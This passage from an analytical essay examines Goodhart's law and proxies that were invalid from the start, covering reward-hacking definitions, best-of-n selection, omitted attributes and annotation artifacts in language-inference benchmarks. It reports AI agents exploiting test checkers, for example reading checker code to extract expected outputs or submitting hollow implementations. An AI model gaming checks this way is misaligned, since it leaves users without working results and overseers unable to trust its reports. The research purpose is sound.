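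Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had earlier given a definition without requiring that the proxy was ever good. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other increases the proxy reward and decreases the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms. The first two proxies in the table come from their paper, and the others are invented. The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues requires a base policy, so the table uses one that picks one of the eight possible sets of rooms at random, which cleans 1.5 rooms on average.

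| Proxy reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Correlation with rooms cleaned | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.82 | Unhackable | A proxy, not hackable |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | Hackable | A proxy, hackable |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0 | Hackable | Not a proxy |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | Hackable | Not a proxy |
| 0, 0, 0 | Undefined | Unhackable | Not a proxy |

A robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic can get the maximum reward by cleaning that one room, even though cleaning the other two would be better for the owner. Under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, this moderately good proxy is hackable, as are a proxy unrelated to the goal and one that is the goal's exact opposite. A proxy that gives no reward for anything is unhackable because it never ranks one policy above another, but it is useless as a guide.

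The verdicts in the table are for a robot that always cleans the same rooms. If the robot can also act at random, even the proxy 1, 1, 0 becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, then scores better on the proxy than always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time, though the owner would much prefer the second policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two always rank policies identically or one of them is constant.

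The two definitions serve different purposes. Skalse and colleagues want to know when it is safe to optimize a proxy, so it makes sense for them to count every way that optimizing it could be unsafe. They admit that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues want to describe what goes wrong when a reasonable proxy fails. Their definition is closer to ordinary usage, but it excludes invalid proxies. They justify it by saying that designers choose proxies which "seem to capture the true objective" under some base distribution of behaviour, but the definition requires that the proxy actually correlate with the true reward. Researchers can check this in a simulator because they wrote the true reward themselves, but a designer who has only imagined how people behave may think the correlation is 0.6 when it is zero.

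More recent work has kept the assumption. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case results than those trained with the earlier method. Under their formula, if the proxy is invalid and r is set to zero, no policy is guaranteed to beat the existing one, so there is no reason to optimize. But the designer has to choose r, and a designer who wrongly assumes a substantial correlation gets a guarantee that covers the wrong set of rewards.

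Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to fix the proxy instead. They write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction, which the system learns by asking people to compare pairs of behaviours. In principle this works for any proxy, even the negative of the true reward R, which a correction of 2R would fix. But the method saves effort mainly when a few corrections are enough, and at first it discourages changes wherever the proxy already agrees with people's choices. If the proxy were wrong nearly everywhere, little of it would be worth keeping, and the designer might do as well to learn a reward from scratch.

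### A limited scope or a missing type?

On one reading, the four-way classification is not wrong to leave out proxies that were invalid from the start, because its definition covers only the collapse of proxies that once worked. Manheim and Garrabrant describe their subject as "a class of simple statistical misalignments" and repeat Garrabrant's remark that there are "(at least) four" mechanisms, so they do not claim to list every way a proxy can fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise describes their work as separating cases without fully formalizing the problem.

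On the other reading, the problem is how people use the classification. Someone whose metric has produced a bad result will often pick the closest of the four types, which will always be one in which the metric used to work.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) study Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark of records of AI agents attempting command-line tasks. Some of the agents earned the reward by exploiting the automatic checker. The benchmark sorts these exploits into 11 categories, and Belenky and colleagues map several of them onto the Goodhart types. They label an agent that reads the checker's code to extract the expected outputs as adversarial. They label "hollow implementations", a category with 2,243 records, as extremal. They reason that the agent satisfies the checker to the point of pathology.

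The extremal label may well be right for many of these records. If a checker passed the programs that people wrote in good faith and rejected the broken ones, it was a sound proxy until agents started looking for shortcuts. But a checker that would accept any file with the right name was never testing whether the program worked. Both would get the same label, although the first failed because of the agent's ingenuity and the second because of its own design. Belenky and colleagues suggest distinguishing such cases by recording the checker's defect alongside the Goodhart type for every exploit. They also say that the type matters because each one needs a different remedy, which makes assigning a type to a failure that has none a more serious mistake.

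Attempts to improve the classification have kept its assumption that the proxy is related to the target at first. *Some Comments* proposes two broader definitions of Goodhart's law, and both begin with an "imperfect but correlated proxy". It also suggests testing the classification by sorting many known examples into the four types. That would be useful, but examples collected as cases of Goodhart's law may already leave out many proxies that never worked. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* aims for a comprehensive account of the causes of Goodhart problems, and it also starts from two variables with a meaningful statistical relationship.

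I think the first reading is correct about the paper and the second is correct about the habit. The premise appears in both the definition and the opening lines, but a reader who knows only the names of the four types will not see it. Anyone using the types as a checklist should first ask whether the proxy tracked the goal in the intended use, and go on to them only if it did.

### What Manheim wrote later

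Later work by Manheim, who co-wrote the classification, suggests that he saw the need for a broader list. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) names four sources of trouble: imperfect correlation, misuse of correlation that creates perverse incentives, the difficulty of finding good metrics, and confusion about the goal. The published version, *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), moves the difficulty of finding suitable data to the top of the list.

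This item covers many proxies that were poor from the start. People tend to measure what is easy to measure, and Manheim writes that the availability of data is "often at best unrelated to usefulness for evaluation". For example, some nutrition research relies on people's own reports of what they eat, which are easy to collect but inaccurate. Total fat intake is also a poor measure of an unhealthy diet. Different fats have different effects, so the total can mislead even if nobody is trying to lower it.

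Manheim also cites the causal account of validity by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden. The 2020 version states that validity requires a causal relationship, and that a metric without one is "invalid" and can do harm. It doesn't mention a decline, so on this account a metric with no causal connection to the goal is invalid from the day someone adopts it.

But Manheim's argument does not separate two causal requirements. On Borsboom's account, the attribute has to cause the score, as a fever causes a high reading on a thermometer. Manheim is mostly concerned with incentives, and warns against rewarding metrics that do not cause the goal. A thermometer is an excellent measure of fever, but it fails Manheim's test because cooling the thermometer does not cure the patient. The same ambiguity affects Manheim's main example, in which a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more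 and starts giving marks for questions. Students then ask pointless questions that get in the way of learning. "Invalid" is the right word for the number of questions as a way of making students learn, since it may never have been any good for that. It is possibly the wrong word for the number of questions as a sign of who was learning, because it may have been a good sign before the marks were introduced, in which case its failure as a sign is a Goodhart effect.

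The last item on Manheim's list concerns the goal itself rather than just the proxy. Manheim observes that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed that the goal was coherent and that people understood it. A committee whose members want different things from a school, such as good citizens, employable graduates and satisfied adults, may have no single goal for a metric to track. If the members' aims conflict badly enough, no metric will correlate positively with all of them. A better proxy will not help until the members agree on what they want to know.

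## What happens to the goal when an invalid proxy is optimized?

Optimizing a sound but imperfect proxy usually advances the goal at first, though further optimization may stop helping or start doing harm. Optimizing a proxy that was invalid from the start doesn't advance the goal even at first.

### Picking the highest scorer

Suppose a school wants to send a good reader to a competition. It tests n pupils and sends the one with the highest score. Test scores M and comprehension G both follow bell curves (strictly, they are jointly normal), with a correlation of ρ. The expected result follows in three steps:

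1. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Each pupil's comprehension is then ρ × M plus a remainder that is independent of M.
2. The school looks only at M, so it favours neither high nor low remainders. The chosen pupil's remainder is zero on average.
3. The chosen pupil's score is, on average, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. This is about 1.54 for 10 pupils, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

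Compared with a random pick, the expected gain in the goal is therefore ρ times the goal's standard deviation times that expected maximum.

| Pupils tested | Gain in the proxy | Gain in the goal, ρ = 0.5 | Gain in the goal, ρ = 0 | Gain in the goal, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 | −0.65 |

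With a correlation of 0.5, comprehension keeps rising as the school tests more pupils, but only half as fast as the score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post on this kind of selection, calls such a proxy "inefficient, but it's not doomed". With a correlation of zero, testing more pupils doesn't help. With a negative correlation, the school does worse than a random pick even when choosing between two pupils, and testing more makes the result worse still.

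The correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers doesn't reliably show which of these is happening. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* proves that, for normal distributions, this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, even while the expected goal keeps rising. Someone who studied only the top scorers could easily conclude that a valid proxy was useless.

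Assuming bell curves also makes the proxy look better, because very large errors are rare under a bell curve. If the proxy is the goal plus an independent error, and huge errors are much more common than huge values of the goal, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that the expected goal rises under light selection and then falls back to its starting value as selection gets stronger. By then, most of the selected options have enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a milder case in which the expected goal levels off. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.5. A random option has an average goal value of 0.5. Options with a proxy value above 1 have an average goal value of 0.66, no matter how far above 1 the proxy value is.

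Under strong selection, a proxy that was sound at first can come to resemble Test B, the reading test that pupils can pass without the passage. But if the error is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy is never worse on average than picking at random. It can be worse than random only if the errors are related to the goal or something limits how high both can go together.

### A proxy that helps and then harms

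Garrabrant illustrates such a limit with two positively correlated quantities that follow bell curves, discarding every point outside a circle around the average. The table below uses a circle of radius 3 and a correlation of 0.5 before the cut.

| Proxy value of the chosen option | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 |

Someone who searches a handful of options will find one with a proxy value of 1 or 2 and a fairly good goal value. If they search millions, they will find one close to the right-hand edge of the circle, where the only points have goal values close to zero. The correlation across all the points is unchanged, but it stops mattering once the search reaches the boundary.

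This rise and fall is the curve people usually draw for Goodhart's law. It also appears in AI systems that use *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model (a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer) picks one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls the curve "characteristic" of the method. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) produced it deliberately in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy score equal to the true score, except among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where they reversed the relationship. As n grew, the chosen answer's true score rose and then fell.

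### What a little optimization can reveal

Under weak optimization pressure, the school can distinguish a proxy that will eventually do harm from one that never worked. It can use its test to choose a few pupils and then interview them to see how well they read. A sound test will pick better readers than a random draw would, Test B will pick average readers, and a reversed measure will pick poor ones. The school can run this check before it relies on the test for anything important.

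An experiment with simulated robots produced both patterns. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A simulator predicted how safe and useful each would be, and the robot carried out the one with the best score. The researchers then added errors to the simulator. In one group of tasks that test safety around people, the robot finished 82% of attempts safely when it chose from 30 candidates but only 70% when it chose from 75.

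In a task that involved placing a frying pan, the predicted positions of objects contained about 10 cm of random noise. Increasing the number of candidate movements from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, but the true score of the same movements stayed close to zero, and the robot almost never finished the task. With an accurate simulator, it finished the task 100% of the time, so the candidates included good movements that the faulty scores had failed to identify.

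Khattar and colleagues highlighted these cases because they showed the problem clearly, and the frying-pan result comes from ten attempts at each number of candidates. Over all 60 tasks, choosing from 75 candidates instead of using a single one raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators, and to 49.8% with the accurate one. A developer who looked only at the average would see a mediocre but useful proxy and miss the task on which it was worthless.

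Weak optimization can mislead for several reasons, most commonly small samples. Suppose a test's true correlation with comprehension is 0.2. Picking the top scorer from 10 pupils then gains 0.31 standard deviations of comprehension on average, but individual pupils vary around that by about a full standard deviation. The school would have to repeat this with about 42 groups of 10 before the expected gain was twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average). With a correlation of 0.5, about seven groups would be enough. A trial with three or four groups could easily make a weak proxy look reversed or a useless one look good.

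Occasionally, the early result is accurate but the trend later reverses. Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns for the true reward as optimization increases: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall and then rise. The last pattern would mislead a tester who cautiously tried only a little optimization. For example, a few excellent readers might get full marks on a test, while weak readers who have learned a trick get 80% and average readers get 60%. The top scorer among five pupils will often be a weak reader who knows the trick, but among 200 it will almost certainly be an excellent reader.

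The method also requires somebody to observe the goal. *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses the strategy of optimizing a proxy until things start to get worse and then stopping. Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy, but points out that when the goal depends on things nobody can measure, people may not know whether it is rising or falling. The effects may also be delayed, and a fall may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster.

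### Choosing a high value and creating one

Changing the world to raise a proxy can have quite different results from using the proxy to choose among existing options. Shoe size and reading ability correlate 0.6 across a primary school because both depend on age. If someone picks the child with the biggest feet out of 10 random pupils, that child's reading will on average be 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92 standard deviations above the school's mean, because the child will probably be one of the older ones. Giving the pupils bigger shoes would raise the proxy without improving anyone's reading.

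Statisticians write the difference as follows, with both quantities in standard deviations from their averages:

- E(G | M = m) = 0.6m is the expected reading ability of a child who turns out to have shoe size m.
- E(G | do(M = m)) = 0 is the expected reading ability of a child whose shoe size somebody has set to m.

A correlation between a proxy and a goal is evidence only about what the goal tends to be when the proxy is observed to be high. A developer or government that acts on the proxy needs to know how the goal will change when the proxy is raised, as does a doctor who prescribes a drug to improve a laboratory value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that people should validate a proxy under the selection and the interventions it will guide. Showing that a proxy works for choosing among options doesn't show that raising it will improve the goal.

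People easily confuse invalid proxies with Goodhart failures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example where a language model's better answers are longer, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and selecting for its score yields longer answers that are no better. This is clearly right if the language model learns to pad its answers, but it is less obvious for selection, since the longest of ten existing answers should usually be one of the more informative ones. The example works for selection if length and quality are related across questions but not among answers to the same question, just as shoe size is related to reading ability across a school but not within a class.

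An unrelated proxy can also harm the goal when people intervene to raise it. If the school only selects on Test B, it gets an average reader, so the test does no direct harm. But if teachers spend the reading hour drilling pupils to spot the longest option, comprehension will probably fall, even though it was uncorrelated with the test beforehand.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an extreme case, comparing an agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes with a highly capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to those wishes. A humanoid robot of the first kind, controlled by an untrained network, falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot maximizing a random function of its camera images would do everything in its power to bring about the highest-scoring scenes, which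 might look nothing like the world we know.

The argument assumes that the present world is far better than most of the worlds such an agent could create, which is plausible because most rearrangements of a city or a power grid would be disastrous. The argument also requires an agent capable enough to make such changes. The zeros in the first table therefore apply to someone who selects on an irrelevant quantity, but they aren't evidence that a powerful agent could pursue one safely.

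### Proxies that leave out part of the goal

Many proxies measure part of the goal and ignore the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI agent whose objective includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective.

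In one of their examples, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so the true value is 16. As the agent shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the true value rises to 20, when all four equal 5. If no attribute can go below zero, the agent continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are at zero. The proxy rises throughout, but the true value ends at about 14.1, lower than at the start.

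Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more general result for cases where any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If an omitted attribute can fall low enough in such a case, optimizing the proxy will eventually bring the true value below any given level.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the model rules out improvements that require no sacrifice, such as sleeping in a bed instead of on the floor. The objection is only partly fair, because the world in the model may start with unused resources. Raising an attribute always uses resources, but while some are unused, the agent can raise one attribute without lowering another.

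Neth gives a small example that shows why these spare resources matter. The goal is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. Neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, then wherever the agent starts, it ends with y at zero and x at about 4.25, since 2 to the power of 4.25 is about 19.

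The first two starting points in the table are Neth's. The middle column assumes that the agent avoids changing y for as long as it can.

| Starting point (x, y) | True value at the start | True value when the spare resources run out | True value when x is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (4, 2) | 6 | 6 | 4.25 |

Optimizing the same proxy does a little good from (2, 2) and a lot of harm from (3, 3). In both cases the true value rises before it falls, so the person would do best to stop the agent early. From (4, 2) there are no spare resources, so every increase in x reduces y, and the loss is larger than the gain. The agent therefore does harm from its first step, just as selection does with a negative correlation. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises the true value near the starting point. By this definition,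 x is valid at (2, 2) and (3, 3) and invalid at (4, 2), although it leaves out half the goal in every case.

Neth argues that the general result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell does not explain such cases well. It is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted attributes can fall far enough, and at (2, 2) the lower bound on y prevents a loss. It is also too strong, because its main condition excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, even though a proxy can fail for those goals too.

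Neth instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. With y at zero, the total can't exceed 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), where the total is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4. To apply the condition to a real decision, we can ask whether people would accept losing all of something the proxy ignores to get as much as possible of what it counts. For example, a university that rewards staff for the number of papers they publish could ask whether people would accept papers of no significance in exchange for as many papers as possible.

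Changing the proxy during optimization can help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the proxy improve the true value if the agent wastes nothing and the proxy covers the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. At (4, 2), a small increase in x uses four times as many resources as the same increase in y, so the person should switch the agent to y. Neth replies that people would have to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and that they use proxies because they can't make those measurements.

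### The cost of a useless proxy

A proxy with no relation to the goal can be wasteful even when it harms nothing directly. Most obviously, it wastes the effort of writing, sitting and marking the test. False confidence can do more damage, and it grows with optimization. Suppose the head teacher believes that Test B correlates 0.6 with comprehension. If she picks the top scorer out of 100 pupils, she will expect a reader about 1.5 standard deviations above average and get an average one. With only 10 pupils, she would have overestimated by 0.92 standard deviations.

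The alternatives that the proxy displaces are harder to see. Neth defines *actual proxy loss* as the value of the status quo minus the value of optimizing the proxy, and *ideal proxy loss* as the best achievable value minus the value of optimizing the proxy. If the school used to choose its competitor at random, switching to Test B has an expected actual loss of zero, and the school will find nothing wrong when it compares results with previous years. The ideal loss may still be large. On Neth's account, people should pursue the goal directly whenever the burden of doing so is smaller than the ideal loss.

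The school could interview ten pupils chosen at random, which would take less than ten hours, and send the best reader. If the teachers' interviews are accurate, that pupil would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in reading ability. But the head has little reason to arrange the interviews while she believes that Test B has already found an equally good reader.

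## Did language-inference benchmarks ever measure inference?

Test B is invented, but AI researchers spent several years relying on benchmarks with a milder version of its flaw. In *natural language inference* (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the labels could apply as follows:

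- *Entailment* (the hypothesis is definitely true): "There are animals outdoors."
- *Neutral* (it might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- *Contradiction* (it is definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Researchers used language inference as a general test of language understanding because choosing the right label seems to require knowing what both sentences mean. In 2018, two groups found that simple classifiers could correctly label about two-thirds of the pairs in the best-known benchmark without seeing the premise.

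### How workers wrote the hypotheses

The sentences about dogs come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For every caption, they wrote one hypothesis of each kind, so the three labels are about equally common and a random guess is right a third of the time. The corpus contains 570,152 pairs.

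By 2017 the best models were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a harder successor, MultiNLI. Its premises come from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Another 387 workers wrote the hypotheses under instructions very similar to SNLI's, producing 433,000 pairs.

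Both teams had four more workers label a sample of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels are correct, but it doesn't show that a model needs the premise to predict them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that people who inspect examples one at a time cannot catch a pattern that appears only across the whole dataset.

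### Labelling without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each sentence as a collection of words and word pairs. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the items in MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34% to 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI with a neural network.

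Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns behind these scores *annotation artifacts*. They come from the way people wrote the examples, and they give away the label without the intended skill. The researchers traced many of them to likely shortcuts:

| Label | Telltale words in SNLI | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | Replace "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with something more general, or an exact number with "at least" |
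| Neutral | tall, sad, first, because | Add a plausible detail or motive that the caption doesn't mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny the caption, put the person to sleep, or turn the dog into a cat |

A worker who has to write a contradiction quickly can use "sleeping" because it conflicts with almost any activity. Poliak and colleagues counted 108 hypotheses containing the word, and 88% of them were contradictions. All 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were also contradictions.

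A hypothesis's length also helps predict its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, because adding a detail makes a sentence longer. About half of those with five words or fewer are entailments, probably because workers often just deleted words from the caption. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their entailment example contains "animals" and "outdoors", and their neutral example adds a purpose, "to catch a stick".

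### When the cues stop working

A cue in a dataset does harm only if models use it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models use a different kind of cue, one that involves both sentences. They found that when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label in MultiNLI's training data is usually entailment (2,158 examples, against 261 with other labels). A model could therefore do well on such pairs by checking for shared words and ignoring their order.

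Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs that they generated from templates. In half of them the rule gives the right answer, and in the other half it fails. It covers three versions of the rule:

1. *Lexical overlap*: the premise implies any sentence made from its words. This fails for "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".
2. *Subsequence*: the premise implies any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
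3. *Constituent*: the premise implies any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, a Google language model first trained on a large body of ordinary text. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%.

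| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, rule gives the right answer | HANS, rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 6% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% |

The items are somewhat hard for people, but people do not make the same mistakes. Mechanical Turk workers got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

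McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. BERT's score on every part of HANS rose to about 100%, while its MultiNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Someone comparing the two versions by MultiNLI score would have thought them equally good. But the retrained model may have partly learned the HANS templates. On another dataset of sentences with shared words, it improved from 28% to 73% on short non-entailments but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

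*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found a more complete failure on a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible *warrants*, the unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model must choose the correct warrant, "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", over "All other search engines redirect to Google".

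*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test on which people without training in reasoning averaged 80%. BERT's best run later came close, at 77%. But the word "not" was a cue to the right answer. It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants without the argument, its best run still scored 71%.

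They then removed the advantage by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other warrant is correct. A model that judges only by the wording of the warrants gets exactly one of each pair right. On this version, BERT scored 53% on its best run and 50% on average. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension".

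"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" also tries to account for the original 77% by taking BERT's score on the warrants alone and adding its gains from also seeing the reason or the claim. This is a weak argument, because it combines the best runs of separate experiments, and BERT averaged only 67% over 20 runs. BERT's fall to chance on the mirrored items is much better evidence.

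### What a partial-input test can prove

Experiments that hide the premise or the argument are *partial-input tests*. Researchers remove a necessary part of the input from every example, train a new model on what remains, and see how well it does. A score well above chance proves that the remaining input contains information about the answers, but a model given the full input may still use the rest.

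In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took SNLI items that simple models had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was a contradiction when the premise put the girl in a green field. They changed the field to the Sahara, which made the hypothesis an entailment. The hypothesis stayed the same, so any cue in it still pointed to the old label. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had trained on the ordinary SNLI data, yet it got 76% to 90% of the edited items right for five of the six possible label changes. It got only 42% right when a neutral item became an entailment. A classifier that treats both sentences as bags of words and short phrases scored 16% overall.

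RoBERTa still uses the cues. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested it on premises with no useful information and found it 23.3 percentage points more accurate on hypotheses with known cues than on those without. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure such reliance, on the different task of finding the error in a record of an AI agent's work. The researchers move a cue within the record but leave the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

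A high partial-input score can also come from legitimate skills. Poliak and colleagues found that their classifier could correctly label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false without any premise, which takes knowledge of the world, though not inference from a premise. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone by working out the missing question and then solving it.

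A low partial-input score proves even less, because a pattern may only appear when the parts are combined. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
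| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels equally often, so a model that sees only one sentence learns nothing about the label from the code word, but one that sees both can get every label right without understanding English. The overlap rule that HANS tests is a natural example of such a pattern. Niven and Kao found another in their mirrored dataset. Partial-input models scored at chance on that dataset, but models trained on mirrored data beat chance by using combinations of words in the claim and the warrant.

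### Did the scores track inference at all?

The argument that these benchmarks never measured inference rests partly on timing. Workers put the cues into SNLI as they wrote it, before anyone could train a model on it, so scores above chance overstated inference from the start. The cues add construct-irrelevant variance, and a lot of it if a classifier that cannot do the task still gets two-thirds of the items right.

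But SNLI scores didn't depend only on these cues. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They then tested three leading models that were given both the premise and the hypothesis.

| Model | SNLI, all items | SNLI, hard items | MultiNLI (matched), all items | MultiNLI (matched), hard items |
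|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 64.1% |

Random guessing would get about a third of the hard items right, and a copy of the premise-blind classifier would get none. The models did much better than either, so they must have been using the premise. Their ranking on the hard items also matches their ranking on the full tests, which suggests that even an inflated score could help a researcher choose the better model.

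This evidence is limited because it covers only three models and "hard" items can contain other cues. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, it solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. A model can also use the premise without doing inference, by checking whether it shares words with the hypothesis. The models also rank differently on HANS. SPINN was the worst of the four on MultiNLI but did better than two of the others on the HANS items where the overlap rule fails, although every score on those items was far below chance.

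On balance, the claim that these benchmarks never measured inference is too strong for SNLI and MultiNLI. RoBERTa's results on the edited premises are hard to explain if training on SNLI taught it nothing about how one sentence bears on another. But it was invalid from the start to conclude that a model scoring near the human level on SNLI could do inference nearly as well as a person. The claim is about right for Niven and Kao's test, at least as applied to BERT. The same test may have worked for people, since those with training in reasoning averaged 91% and those without it averaged 80%.

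When SNLI was used as intended, its scores had this problem from the start. A model usually has to train on thousands of SNLI pairs before it can exploit the word "sleeping", and because training is a form of optimization, someone could call this a Goodhart failure. But Bowman and colleagues released SNLI with 550,152 training pairs and intended researchers to train on them, so that optimization was part of the benchmark's intended use.

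The objection has more force when a model hasn't trained on the benchmark. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave general-purpose language models at most a handful of examples in the prompt, too few to reveal most of the cues. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some NLI benchmarks, and the researchers found no sign that seeing test sentences during training had raised the scores. They checked 40 of the MultiNLI items that the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, got wrong, and all were open to interpretation to some degree. SNLI and MultiNLI may therefore be better tests of these models than of the models they were designed for.

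### Were the crowd workers optimizing?

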